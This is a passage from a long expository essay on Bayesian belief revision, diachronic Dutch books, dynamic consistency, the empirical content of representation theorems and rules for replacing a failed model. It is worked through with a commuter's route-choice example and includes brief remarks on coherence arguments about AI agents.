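| Sale of a ticket worth $100 in a jam | – | – | +$35 | +$35 − $100 |
| Net result | $73.86 in the evening | −$10.70 | −$10.70 | −$10.70 |

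Every price is fair by the commuter's probabilities at the time. The first two tickets amount to paying $63.16 for a bet on a jam, refunded if there is no warning. After a warning, the commuter sells that bet for $35 and so loses $28.16. The third ticket spreads this loss over the mornings with and without a warning. If the commuter overreacted to warnings, the bookie would reverse all the bets.

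The loss is (0.63 − 0.35) × 0.38 of the stake, where 0.38 is the probability of a warning, so an agent that departs from Bayes' rule only on very unlikely evidence can lose only a small fraction of the stake. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule is safe from this kind of Dutch book.

The bookie has to know the commuter's reaction in advance to decide whether to sell or buy the tickets. Gallow shows why this matters in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of a claim pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true. Later evidence lowers their confidence to 40 per cent, and they pay another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is false. They have spent $1.20 for a guaranteed return of $1, but they did nothing irrational, because the evidence might have raised their confidence instead.

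An agent with no fixed rule is therefore hard to exploit. Bas van Fraassen made this point, and *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* also says that no Dutch book can be made against an agent for choosing new probabilities after seeing the evidence, however it chooses them. The Dutch book argument counts against a policy of departing from Bayes' rule, but doesn't show that an agent needs a policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bookie can sometimes still guarantee a profit by adding a side bet if the commuter assigns a definite probability to reacting in a particular way, but the commuter may not have such a probability either.

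David Christensen objects that bets placed at different times don't reveal an inconsistency, because changing one's mind isn't contradicting oneself. The reply in the encyclopedia is that a plan to depart from Bayesian updating is already part of the agent's current state of mind. This evening the commuter gives a jam a probability of 0.63 given a warning, but plans to give it 0.35 on hearing one. That seems to be a real tension, though a weaker one than holding two conflicting probabilities at once.

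### Choosing a revision rule by its expected utility

In 1976 Peter Brown gave an argument that doesn't need a bookie. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents it, an agent knows it will learn exactly one of a list of propositions and then choose the act that is best by its revised probabilities. It has to decide today how it will revise them. The value of a revision rule is the expected utility of the acts it will lead to.

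Conditioning maximises expected utility for the same reason that it carries out the best plan. Expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible report, and an agent who conditions makes every term as large as possible, so no other rule can have a higher expected utility. For the commuter, conditioning averages 28.1 minutes and moving to 0.35 averages 32. Another rule may tie with conditioning in some decisions, but any such rule does worse in others.

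*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) applies the same reasoning to an agent that cares only about having accurate beliefs. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the squared difference between the commuter's probability for a jam and the truth, which is 1 if there is a jam and 0 if not. By the evening's probabilities, the expected inaccuracy after a warning is 0.23 if the commuter moves to 0.63 and 0.31 if they move to 0.35. Under this kind of measure, conditioning is the only rule that minimises expected inaccuracy.

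This version requires an extra premise, that whichever probability function an agent holds, she must expect it to be more accurate than any other. James Joyce defended the premise by imagining an agent who learns the objective chances. Any probability function could turn out to match them, in which case it would be the only rational one to hold, so under a good measure of accuracy she shouldn't expect another to be more accurate. Alan Hájek has disputed this.

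Both versions score the rules by the evening's probabilities. A commuter who has woken up believing 0.35 may reply that the old probabilities naturally favour the revision based on them. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) therefore scores the rules after the agent has its evidence, counting only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Conditioning still scores best, but the agent continues to weigh those possibilities by its old probabilities. If the commuter no longer trusts the old probabilities, the argument gives no reason to return to them.

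### Why honour an earlier plan?

The best argument for keeping the plan is that the commuter had already considered in the evening what to do after a warning, so hearing one gives them no reason to reconsider. If they had also seen traffic flowing freely, they would have evidence the plan didn't account for, and dynamic consistency would not require them to take the tunnel.

So if the commuter has heard only a warning, the move to 0.35 must come from something other than the evidence. If the cause was a slip or a bad mood, they have no reason to drop the plan. But they may have thought about the station overnight and concluded that it was never as reliable as they had assumed. The plan then rests on what they now consider a mistake, and it is hard to see why they should follow it.

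An agent's earlier self is sometimes a better judge than its later self. In Christensen's example, someone has taken a drug that will make them believe in an hour that they can fly. They should plan to stay off the roof, and nobody would want their later self to reconsider that plan. Dynamic consistency requires the two selves to agree, but it doesn't determine which should defer to the other.

An agent could also keep to the plan without changing its beliefs back. Edward McClennen called such agents resolute. A resolute commuter has a credence of 0.35 and thinks the bridge would be a minute faster, but takes the tunnel because that was the plan. This saves the 3.9 minutes, but only because the commuter behaves exactly like someone who conditions. On the constructivist view, the commuter's choices over time can be represented as maximising expected utility, and the credence of 0.35 plays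 no part in that representation. On the realist view, the commuter's beliefs are still not Bayesian, and the choice of the tunnel doesn't maximise expected utility given the beliefs the commuter holds when making it.

Memory can also protect an agent from a Dutch book. After a warning, the commuter could look at the three tickets and refuse the bookie's $35, since accepting would guarantee a loss. They would then lose $45.70 if the bridge is clear and gain $54.30 if it is jammed. Again, a conditioning agent would do the same, because at a probability of 0.63 the ticket is worth much more than $35. But remembering past bets doesn't help with the choice of route. Taking the bridge never guarantees a loss on any particular morning, so the commuter would notice nothing wrong and go on losing 3.9 minutes on average.

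Another reply is that the commuter may see the loss coming and refuse the first three tickets. Armendt (1992) discusses this objection in *Dutch Strategies for Diachronic Rules*. Refusing them avoids the loss, but the commuter then turns down bets that are fair by their own probabilities.

### Ambiguity and what can still happen

Agents that dislike unknown probabilities face a harder choice. Galanis illustrates this with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", a pattern named after Daniel Ellsberg. In both cases it prefers the bet with a known chance of winning. No single probability for red fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third.

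Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. If the ball is yellow, both bets in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, "red or yellow" pays exactly when "red" does, and "black or yellow" pays exactly when "black" does. An agent that considers only what can still happen must then rank the two pairs in the same way. If it ranks "black" at least as high as "red", it loses its earlier preference for "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". If it ranks "red" above "black", it reverses its earlier preference for "black". Either way, it violates dynamic consistency.

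Neither red nor yellow has a known chance, but the chance of getting one or the other is exactly two thirds. That known chance made a bet on "red or yellow" attractive, and the bet loses it once yellow is ruled out.

An agent that gives up dynamic consistency may prefer to stay ignorant. If it would take "black or yellow" after learning that the ball isn't yellow, then by its present preferences it is better off not finding out whether the ball is yellow. Galanis proves that an agent never prefers to avoid information exactly when one direction of dynamic consistency holds, which is that learning something never reverses the agent's preference between two acts.

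The agent can instead give up what economists call consequentialism, the rule that only outcomes that can still happen matter. It then keeps its bet on "red or yellow" because of what yellow would have paid. Galanis's framework allows this by letting preferences depend on the act the agent chose earlier. The drawback is that two agents with the same evidence and options may rank those options differently, purely because of payoffs that neither can now receive.

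A third proposal restricts the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent judges each bet by its worst case over a set of probability functions. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) cite a result that such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if combining any member's probabilities for the evidence with any other member's probabilities given the evidence always produces a member of the set. They suggest adding members until the set is rectangular.

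In the urn, that would allow the chance of black to be anything between one ninth and 1, although the agent knows it is exactly one third, because 40 of the 120 balls are black. The agent would then prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so achieving consistency this way removes the preference it was meant to accommodate.

Tallon and Vergnaud (2006), in *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency*, instead weaken dynamic consistency so that it doesn't imply the full sure-thing principle. Agents with sets of probabilities can satisfy this weaker version when the information only reduces uncertainty about the urn's contents. But in Galanis's example the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, which is information about the draw, so the conflict remains.

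### Listing the evidence in advance

All these arguments assume that the agent knows beforehand what it might learn. The Dutch book and expected-utility arguments also assume that the possible reports exclude one another. In an example of Gallow's, someone is about to learn either that a hidden object is green or that it is spherical, though it may be both. Suppose they think a green cube, a blue sphere and a green sphere equally likely. Conditioning on either report raises their probability for a green sphere from one third to one half. A bookie can therefore buy from them, for 33 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if the object is a green sphere, and sell it back afterwards for 50.

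Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that the policy that maximises expected accuracy in general is to condition on the fact that one has learned something, and not just on what one has learned. If a coin toss decides which fact people learn about a green sphere, conditioning on "I learned that it is green" leaves the probability that it is a green sphere at one third. Gallow concludes that Dutch books can't justify conditioning, because whether an agent is open to one depends on what else it might have learned. Schoenfield's rule still requires the agent to assign a probability to learning each thing.

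Evidence the agent never anticipated is a bigger problem. Gallow notes the usual assumption that the agent never recognises new possibilities, and Hammond works with a fixed set of states, leaving trees that unexpectedly gain branches to other work. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) considers an agent that receives evidence to which it had assigned no probability. The agent should revise as though some extension of its prior had covered that evidence. But this requirement rules out very little when there is only one revision to explain. If the commuter had never thought about traffic reports, raising the probability of a jam from 0.3 to 0.35 after a warning would fit an extended prior on which warnings are about 1.26 times as likely in a jam as on a clear morning. Raising it to 0.63 would fit one on which they are four times as likely.

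The closed bridge wasn't on the commuter's list either, so the evening's plan included no instruction for it. The commuter therefore couldn't have departed from the plan, whatever they did on finding the bridge closed.

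## How much the representation rules out

If nothing a commuter did could count as departing from the plan, then following the plan is not a test. Likewise, if the theory counts any behaviour as maximising expected utility with changing beliefs, describing an agent this way does not help us predict what it will do.

### A utility function for any behaviour

For any agent, there is a utility function that ranks its actual history above all others, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out. Suppose a commuter chooses routes by tossing a coin, and in one week takes the bridge, the tunnel, the tunnel, the bridge and the tunnel. These choices maximise a utility function on whole weeks that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence and 0 to every other. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a utility function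 that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

The utility in this construction depends only on which routes the commuter takes, so the best choice is the same whatever probability the commuter assigns to a jam. The representation would fit equally well if the commuter revised that probability by Bayes' rule or at random.

Grace is discussing an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who used the construction to show that a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that the argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

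We can block the construction by restricting what utility can depend on. If the commuter cares only about minutes lost, tossing a coin is a mistake on any morning when one route is faster on average. Similarly, the agent with circular preferences pays for every swap. If it prefers more money to less, no utility function on the options and money can explain this behaviour. A utility function on histories can, because the agent may enjoy swapping. The restriction is therefore a substantive claim about what the agent wants, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

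Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a reason to expect few agents that swap in circles. Such agents end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that appear to maximise something. That is plausible for traders and animals, but in some environments agents lose nothing by swapping in circles.

Another way is to ask for a simple description. A record of 250 mornings' choices between two routes takes 250 bits, one per morning, and the made-to-measure utility function is this record in another form. By contrast, one sentence is enough to describe a commuter who picks the route with the shorter expected time, initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to a jam, and listens to a station that is right four times out of five. If this description matches all 250 choices, we have learned something about the commuter and can predict the next choice. We can't use the made-to-measure function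 to predict choices, because we can write it down only after they are made.

Simplicity has limits as a test. How simple a description is depends on the language we write it in, and for some agents, such as one that only twitches, the shortest description doesn't mention utility.

### Fitting Bayes' rule to any beliefs

Suppose instead that an observer can see the agent's beliefs directly and wants to know only whether the agent revises them by Bayes' rule. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, studies this question under conditions that favour the observer. A large group of people share a prior, respond to evidence in the same way and receive independent pieces of it. The observer sees everyone's exact probabilities before and after they receive the evidence, but doesn't know what evidence they received or expected.

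Molavi proves that the beliefs fit Bayes' rule if and only if there is some number *c* such that, for every event E,

average posterior of E ≤ *c* × prior of E.

With finitely many states, this requires only that any state with zero probability keeps it. If the group initially thought every state was possible, any posteriors will fit.

Molavi's example has two states, which could be a jammed bridge and a clear one. Everyone starts with a probability of 0.5 for a jam. This rises to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 otherwise. The average posterior is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.95, which seems to violate the martingale property. Changing the weights would not remove the violation, because no weighted average of 0.8 and 1 equals 0.5.

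But the martingale property concerns what the commuters themselves expect. Suppose they get their evidence from an electronic road sign. Amber moves them to 0.8 and red to 1. They also think the sign often shows green, although it never does.

| | Amber | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, with a jam | 0.100 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Expected, with a clear bridge | 0.025 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
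| Actual, with a jam | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Actual, with a clear bridge | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |

Given the commuters' expectations, the probability of a jam is 0.1/0.125 = 0.8 after amber and 1 after red. Green would have lowered it to 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. They expected green half the time, so their expected posterior was 0.1 + 0.375 + 0.025 = 0.5, as the martingale property requires.

The actual frequencies in the table are Molavi's. Many sets of expectations would work, and a simple recipe produces one whenever the inequality holds. Here the average posterior probability of a jam is 1.9 times the prior, so *c* = 2 is large enough. The recipe assigns a total probability of 1/*c* to the evidence that actually occurs, in its true proportions, and the rest to evidence that never occurs. The belief that would follow this second kind of evidence is set to bring the average posterior back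 to the prior, and the inequality guarantees that it has no negative probabilities.

These commuters follow Bayes' rule, but they are badly misinformed. The real sign has nothing to do with the traffic, and half of those who become certain of a jam are wrong. An observer with only this data therefore can't distinguish people who misapply the rule from people who apply it correctly but have false beliefs about their evidence.

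Knowing that the commuters are right about how often the bridge jams doesn't help the observer, since the true and expected totals for a jam are both 0.5. According to Molavi, watching for more periods doesn't help either, nor does seeing some of the evidence if the commuters may also have had private evidence.

In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved a forerunner of the theorem, which showed when a single change of belief can come from conditioning in some larger space of possibilities. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) extends their result to a complete list of the posteriors an agent might adopt. Conditioning can produce that list if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors on it. A list containing only 0.8 and 1 fails this condition, and Huttegger takes such a failure as a sign that the change isn't a response to evidence. The list for Molavi's commuters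 meets the condition because it includes 0.05, though nobody ever sees them adopt that posterior.

*Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers a group of people who share their beliefs and choose repeatedly as they learn. Some patterns of choice would refute the model, but whenever a sequence of beliefs explains the choices, Bayes' rule could have produced those beliefs. An observer also cannot tell from the choices whether the people are learning about something fixed or something that changes.

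Molavi's theorem leaves in place only one restriction, on events with probability zero, and an agent can satisfy it and still be unreasonable. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) describe a graduate student who is certain of being one of the best economists in the world. When the student fails an exam, Bayes' rule leaves that certainty unchanged and raises the probability that the professors aren't intelligent enough to recognise genius. Gilboa and colleagues say we may agree that the student is deluded, even though the student may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout.

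A slightly less dogmatic student could recover. If the student allowed a one-in-a-million chance of being ordinary, and thought each failure 100 times as likely for an ordinary student as for a genius, three failures would bring the odds to about even. But a student who thinks that jealous professors fail everyone would learn nothing from the failures, even without assigning zero probability to anything, and this prior is as consistent as the first.

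Gilboa and colleagues trace the problem to economists' habit of putting every uncertainty, including how people get their information, into one enormous state space. Any evidence that might justify a prior then belongs inside the space, so the prior has to describe beliefs held before that evidence came in. Bayes' rule explains how such an agent updates its beliefs, but not which prior it should start with.

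### What the observer has to know

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, reach a similar result about laboratory experiments. If nothing limits what subjects believe about the experiment, "anything goes", and apparent overconfidence or stubbornness can always be explained as standard updating by someone with an unusual view of the set-up. The theory becomes testable again if the experimenter limits those views, for instance by generating the information during the session.

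How much it regains depends on what the observer may assume about the subjects' expectations. Molavi shows that Shmaya and Yariv's condition on beliefs applies when subjects expect exactly the kinds of evidence that can occur. The requirement that the average posterior equal the prior applies when they also know how often each kind occurs. The table compares Molavi's example with a variant in which the lower posterior is 0.4 instead of 0.8.

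| What people know about their evidence | What a prior of 0.5 requires | 0.8 (¼) and 1 (¾) | 0.4 (¼) and 1 (¾) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps nothing | Nothing | Fits | Fits |
| Which kinds can occur | Posteriors on both sides of 0.5, or no change | Ruled out | Fits |
| How often each kind occurs | Posteriors that average 0.5 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Most people who use averages to test for rational updating rely on the last row. If the data fail the test, either the subjects don't follow Bayes' rule or they have false beliefs about how the evidence arises, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

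The observer can rule out much more if they know everything the agent is uncertain about. Suppose the commuter is uncertain only about whether the bridge is jammed, and there are no signs or stations. The commuter can then learn either nothing or the answer, so their posterior probability of a jam can only be 0.5, 0 or 1. Molavi thinks an observer can come close to knowing this much in a well-controlled experiment, but not with field data.

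It also helps to ask people what they expect to believe later. Commuters who predict that their belief will end up only at 0.8 or 1 cannot be following Bayes' rule from a prior of 0.5. Those who predict green half the time can be following the rule but are mistaken about the sign.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to recommendations from an AI system, gets sharp predictions by assuming that subjects hold only certain beliefs about the system. Without that assumption, Bayesian updating would be effectively untestable for subjects whose initial probability is strictly between 0 and 1. It would still make predictions about subjects who start at 0 or 1, but the data contradict those predictions.

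Knowing how the evidence arises doesn't settle everything, because the agent may doubt that description. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, consider agents who give probability τ to the evidence arising as described and 1 − τ to its arising in some other way. Such doubt could explain why the commuter moved to only 0.35 after a warning, instead of 0.63. If the commuter suspects that the station might broadcast a warning every morning regardless, Bayes' rule gives 0.35 when τ is about 0.32.

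This explanation has a testable consequence, so it can't account for just any response. Suppose the station issues warnings a tenth as often, on 8 per cent of jammed mornings and 2 per cent of clear ones. Warnings are still four times as likely in a jam, so a commuter with complete trust would again move to 0.63. The suspicious commuter would move only to 0.31, because a station this sparing would rarely issue a warning, and the warning probably came from one that always does. A commuter who trusts the station but habitually underreacts to the ratio would again move to 0.35.

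Noor and Yang consider an agent who reacts differently to a signal when it becomes rarer but its likelihood ratio stays the same. They prove that if the agent meets all their other conditions for Bayesian updating, the agent must be a Bayesian with this kind of doubt. Under several well-known non-Bayesian rules, the response depends only on the ratio. An agent's reaction to a single warning can't distinguish these explanations, but a series of reactions to stations that issue warnings at different rates can.

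### Separating beliefs from wants

Even a complete set of choices does not determine what an agent believes if the value of an outcome can depend on the state in which it occurs. Someone who assigns a jam a probability of 0.6, instead of the commuter's 0.3, would make the same choices as the commuter if their employer were understanding about jams, so that a lost minute counted for only 0.5 on a jammed morning and 1.75 on a clear one.

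| | Chance of a jam | Weight of a minute, clear | Weight of a minute, jammed | Bridge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original commuter | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 | 35 |
| Other commuter | 0.6 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 1.75 × 20 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 60 = 32 | 35 |

The two agree about every route, because only the product of probability and weight matters, and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In general, we can replace the probabilities P with any others, Q, that are zero in the same states, if we multiply the utilities in each state by P(*s*)/Q(*s*). Bets don't reveal which probabilities an agent holds, because a dollar can also be worth more to the agent on a clear morning.

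Learning does not distinguish the two commuters either. After a warning from the good station, the original commuter's probability of a jam is 0.63 and the other's is 0.86, but both take the tunnel. They will keep making the same choices after any further evidence, provided they agree about how likely that evidence is in each state, so two quite different sequences of beliefs account for the same lifetime of choices.

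The same manoeuvre recasts a change of belief as a change of taste. The commuter chose the tunnel after the traffic announcer's warning raised their probability of a jam from 0.3 to 0.5. A commuter who still put the probability at 0.3 could have made the same choice if they had started to care more about minutes on jammed mornings and less about minutes on clear ones.

Savage's theorem delivers exactly one probability function only because it considers only utilities that are the same in every state. His axiom that outcomes keep their ranking across states doesn't rule out the other commuter, who also prefers a shorter trip every morning. Choosing the representation with constant utilities is a convention, and it gives the person's real beliefs only if their real utilities are constant.

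Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, doubt that the probabilities and utilities a representation theorem assigns to an agent are the agent's actual beliefs and desires. They argue more broadly that such theorems cannot serve as the foundation of decision theory. We could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. Or suppose Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow kept his own preferences. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer matched what he believed and desired.

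Drawing conclusions about anyone's actual beliefs from the theorem requires a further assumption, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that none will do. If the assumption is empirical, it conflicts with what we know about people. Many shoppers will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Utility can be made to fit these choices by counting the shoppers' enjoyment of a bargain on groceries, but if it includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it is only "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it is trivial. If the assumption isn't empirical, they think the resulting notions of belief and utility are uninteresting.

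The same gap affects the use of the theorems as advice. Someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom may still have incoherent beliefs, so proving that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms doesn't by itself show that beliefs ought to be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg would rather leave the nature of belief and desire to psychology and defend rules of choice the way people defend ethical principles, by considering how well the rules fit our judgements about cases.

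This objection is strong against anyone who wants to infer beliefs from preferences using only a representation theorem, but weaker against a constructivist who only wants a compact summary of someone's preferences. Such a summary can still be tested against the person's next choice, as long as the constructivist doesn't invent a new utility function every time a prediction fails.

### Changing the agent's environment

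An observer can learn much more by altering the agent's situation. Suppose the observer controls the chance of a jam, α, and announces it every morning. The observer knows that the commuter wants to lose as few minutes as possible and that both of them expect 20 minutes for a clear crossing and 35 for the tunnel, but doesn't know how long the commuter thinks a jammed crossing takes. As α rises, the commuter switches to the tunnel at 0.25. At that point the two routes must look equally good, so if T is the time the commuter expects in a jam,

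0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × T = 35,

which gives T = 80. If the commuter switches at 0.375 a year later, T has fallen to 60, and the observer has detected a change in the commuter's world model.

Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this trick to a whole network of causes. Testers alter individual variables in the agent's environment or hide them from view, and tell the agent what they did each time. If the agent always responds with the best available policy, the testers can work out from its responses which of the variables affecting its success cause which others, and with what probabilities. If its policy is always within δ of the best, they recover an approximate model, with an error bound that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The exceptions are rare coincidences such as exact ties.

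Doing well under so many alterations requires far more than having some utility function. Levine's example is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. To cope with such rewirings, an agent would need to keep track of what each mechanism does.

The theorem covers only decisions that affect the agent's score directly, without first changing other variables that influence the score. Richens, Everitt and David Abel have a companion result for agents that pursue goals in several steps. If an agent can handle chains of *n* sub-goals, one can extract from its policy the probabilities with which its actions change the environment. The error shrinks like 1/√*n*, even if the agent usually fails. Neither result shows that the agent stores a model internally, so a constructivist and a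 realist could accept both.

The testers in Richens and Everitt's theorem also have to know what the agent wants. The switch at 0.25 would also fit a commuter who expects a jammed crossing to take 60 minutes but counts every minute after the fortieth twice, so that the jam counts as 80. The observer could distinguish the two commuters by making every jam last exactly 60 minutes and telling the commuter so. The one who had expected 80 minutes would then switch at 0.375, while the one who double-counts the later minutes would still switch at 0.25. But this test assumes that a minute matters as much on a jammed morning as on a clear one. Levine notes that without some such assumption, behaviour can't reveal both an agent's goal and its world model.

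## Replacing a model that has failed

After ten jams in a row, the commuter stopped assuming that every morning has the same chance of a jam and adopted the roadworks explanation. Economists have tried to state rules for replacing a model in this way and to work out what an agent loses by following them.

### Where Bayes' rule runs out

After an event of probability zero, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and dynamic consistency allows any choice. Suppose the commuter is certain that the bridge never jams on a Sunday, and one Sunday it does. The commuter could then adopt any belief about the following Sunday without violating either requirement.

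Game theorists often run into this problem, because a player needs some belief about an opponent who has made a move the player had ruled out.

The ten jams are different because the old model gave them a small but positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies. But the rule can't lead the commuter to the roadworks story, because the commuter had given that story no probability.

### Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing rule

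Pietro Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule that covers both cases. The agent has a utility function, a threshold ε between 0 and 1, and a prior over priors, ρ, which gives a weight to each of several probability functions, which we can think of as models. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. Before any evidence arrives, it picks the model with the largest weight and maximises expected utility using that model alone.
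2. When it learns E, it checks how probable its model made E. If the probability is above ε, it keeps the model and conditions on E as usual.
3. If the probability is ε or less, it multiplies the weight of every model by the probability that the model gave to E. It adopts the model with the largest product and conditions that model on E.

Suppose an agent gives weight 0.95 to a model in which a coin is fair and 0.05 to one in which it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and has a threshold of 5 per cent. The table compares this agent with a Bayesian who has the same weights but averages the two models.

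| Heads in a row | Chance with a fair coin | Updated weight of the biased coin | Agent's chance of heads next | Bayesian's chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

After five heads the fair coin fails the test, but it still has slightly more weight than the biased one, so the agent picks it again. After the sixth head the agent switches wholly to the biased coin and expects heads with probability 0.9, while the Bayesian's probability of heads has risen steadily to 0.76. If the seventh toss is tails, the fair coin again has more weight and the agent returns to 0.5. Luo and Qian (2022) prove in *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating* that the order in which the agent receives its information doesn't affect its final belief, so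 a tail followed by six heads would also leave it at 0.5.

The weights keep the agent from switching too easily. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes agents who follow a "best-fit" rule, adopting whichever model makes the evidence most probable, regardless of how plausible the model was beforehand. Such an agent would conclude from a single head that the coin was biased.

Ortoleva's agent always maximises expected utility given its current probabilities, but it can reverse its decision about the same bet over time. Suppose it is offered a ticket that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the seventh toss is heads, with the deal called off unless the first six are heads. Before the first toss, the agent thinks the ticket would be worth 50 cents and turns it down. After six heads, it thinks the ticket is worth 90 cents and buys it. The Bayesian values the ticket at 76 cents and buys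 it on both occasions.

### The axiom that replaces dynamic consistency

Ortoleva's agent breaks dynamic consistency, so the rule needs another axiom, which Ortoleva calls Dynamic Coherence, to connect the agent's beliefs before and after it learns something. If news that the bridge is jammed would make the commuter certain that there are roadworks, and news of roadworks would make the commuter certain that the bridge is jammed, then Dynamic Coherence requires the commuter to have the same preferences after either piece of news. The same applies to longer circles, in which each piece of news makes the agent certain of the next and the last makes it certain of the first.

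A Bayesian automatically satisfies this condition when all the events have positive probability. Ortoleva applies it to events of probability zero as well.

Ortoleva proves that the hypothesis-testing rule can describe an agent if and only if the agent meets this axiom and two others. One is that the agent maximises expected utility whatever it has learned, and always ranks outcomes the same way. The other is that it ignores what an act would have yielded in states it now knows to be false. Its threshold can be set to zero if and only if it is also dynamically consistent. It is then an ordinary Bayesian, except that it also has beliefs to use after an event it thought impossible.

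The theorem restricts belief revision less than it appears to. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, points out that if an agent never becomes certain of more than it has been told, the circles in the axiom can consist only of the same event repeated, so Dynamic Coherence rules out nothing. ρ can be chosen to fit practically any revision of beliefs, and the threshold can be as close to 1 as we like, so the axioms don't imply that the agent rarely replaces its model.

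Ortoleva was aware of part of this danger, so the rule requires that there always be a single best model. Otherwise, we could give every conceivable probability function the same weight and describe any agent that maximises expected utility at each moment. But if Weinstein is right, this requirement doesn't help much. The coin example makes definite predictions because it specifies the two models, their weights and the threshold in advance, and none of these come from the axioms.

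### The price of an occasional switch

An agent that departs from Bayes' rule is open to a Dutch book, as the coin example shows. Suppose a bookie knows that the agent will move to 0.9 after six heads. The bookie and the agent make the first two bets below before the first toss, and the third only if the first six tosses are heads.

| | Before the first toss | A tail in the first six | Six heads, then tails | Seven heads |
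|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sells a ticket worth $100 if all seven are heads | +$0.78 | 0 | 0 | −$100 |
| Agent buys a ticket worth $90 if the first six are heads | −$1.41 | 0 | +$90 | +$90 |
| After six heads, agent pays $90 for a ticket worth $100 if the seventh is heads | – | – | −$90 | −$90 + $100 |
| Net result | −$0.63 | −$0.63 | −$0.63 | −$0.63 |

The agent loses 63 cents whatever happens, although the bets involve tickets worth as much as $100. Weinstein proves that the guaranteed loss is also small relative to the stakes for other agents that rarely break Bayes' rule. A paradigm shift is any revision that doesn't follow Bayes' rule, and α is the probability that the agent initially gives to ever having one. The guaranteed loss from a Dutch book is at most α times the largest total gain or loss on bets made after a shift. In the example, α is 1/64 and the agent stakes $90 after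 the shift, so the limit is $1.41. An agent that initially sees a 5 per cent chance of ever shifting, and never risks more than $100 afterwards, can't be made to lose more than $5 for certain.

The agent accepts only bets that it considers fair or better at the time. Until a shift occurs, it updates only by conditioning, so the bets it makes are also fair or better by its initial probabilities. Only bets made after a shift can be unfavourable by those probabilities, and the agent initially sees only an α chance of ever making such bets.

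"Small" therefore refers only to the loss that a bookie could guarantee, in proportion to the stakes, and α comes from the agent's original model. If that model is badly wrong, a shift may be almost certain, and the agent may lose a great deal on bets it would have refused under a better model. Weinstein doesn't count these as losses from inconsistency, since a consistent agent with false beliefs would suffer them too.

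A low threshold doesn't guarantee a low α. With a fair coin, every sequence of five tosses has a probability of 1/32, so an agent with a 5 per cent threshold will reconsider its model after any five tosses. If it found a new model to suit each sequence, it would be certain to shift, and Weinstein's limit would not protect it. Statisticians face the same problem when they run many tests on the same data. In the coin example, the weights prevent this. The agent adopts the biased coin only if it makes the observed tosses more than 19 times as probable as the fair coin does, and a fair coin has at most a 1 in 19 chance of producing such a sequence, however long the tossing goes on.

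An agent can also keep α low without listing every switch it might make. Weinstein suggests that when the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it should decide which later observations would make it change its model. Those observations must still be improbable under the current model when the agent decides, and it must keep the running total of their probabilities from exceeding α.

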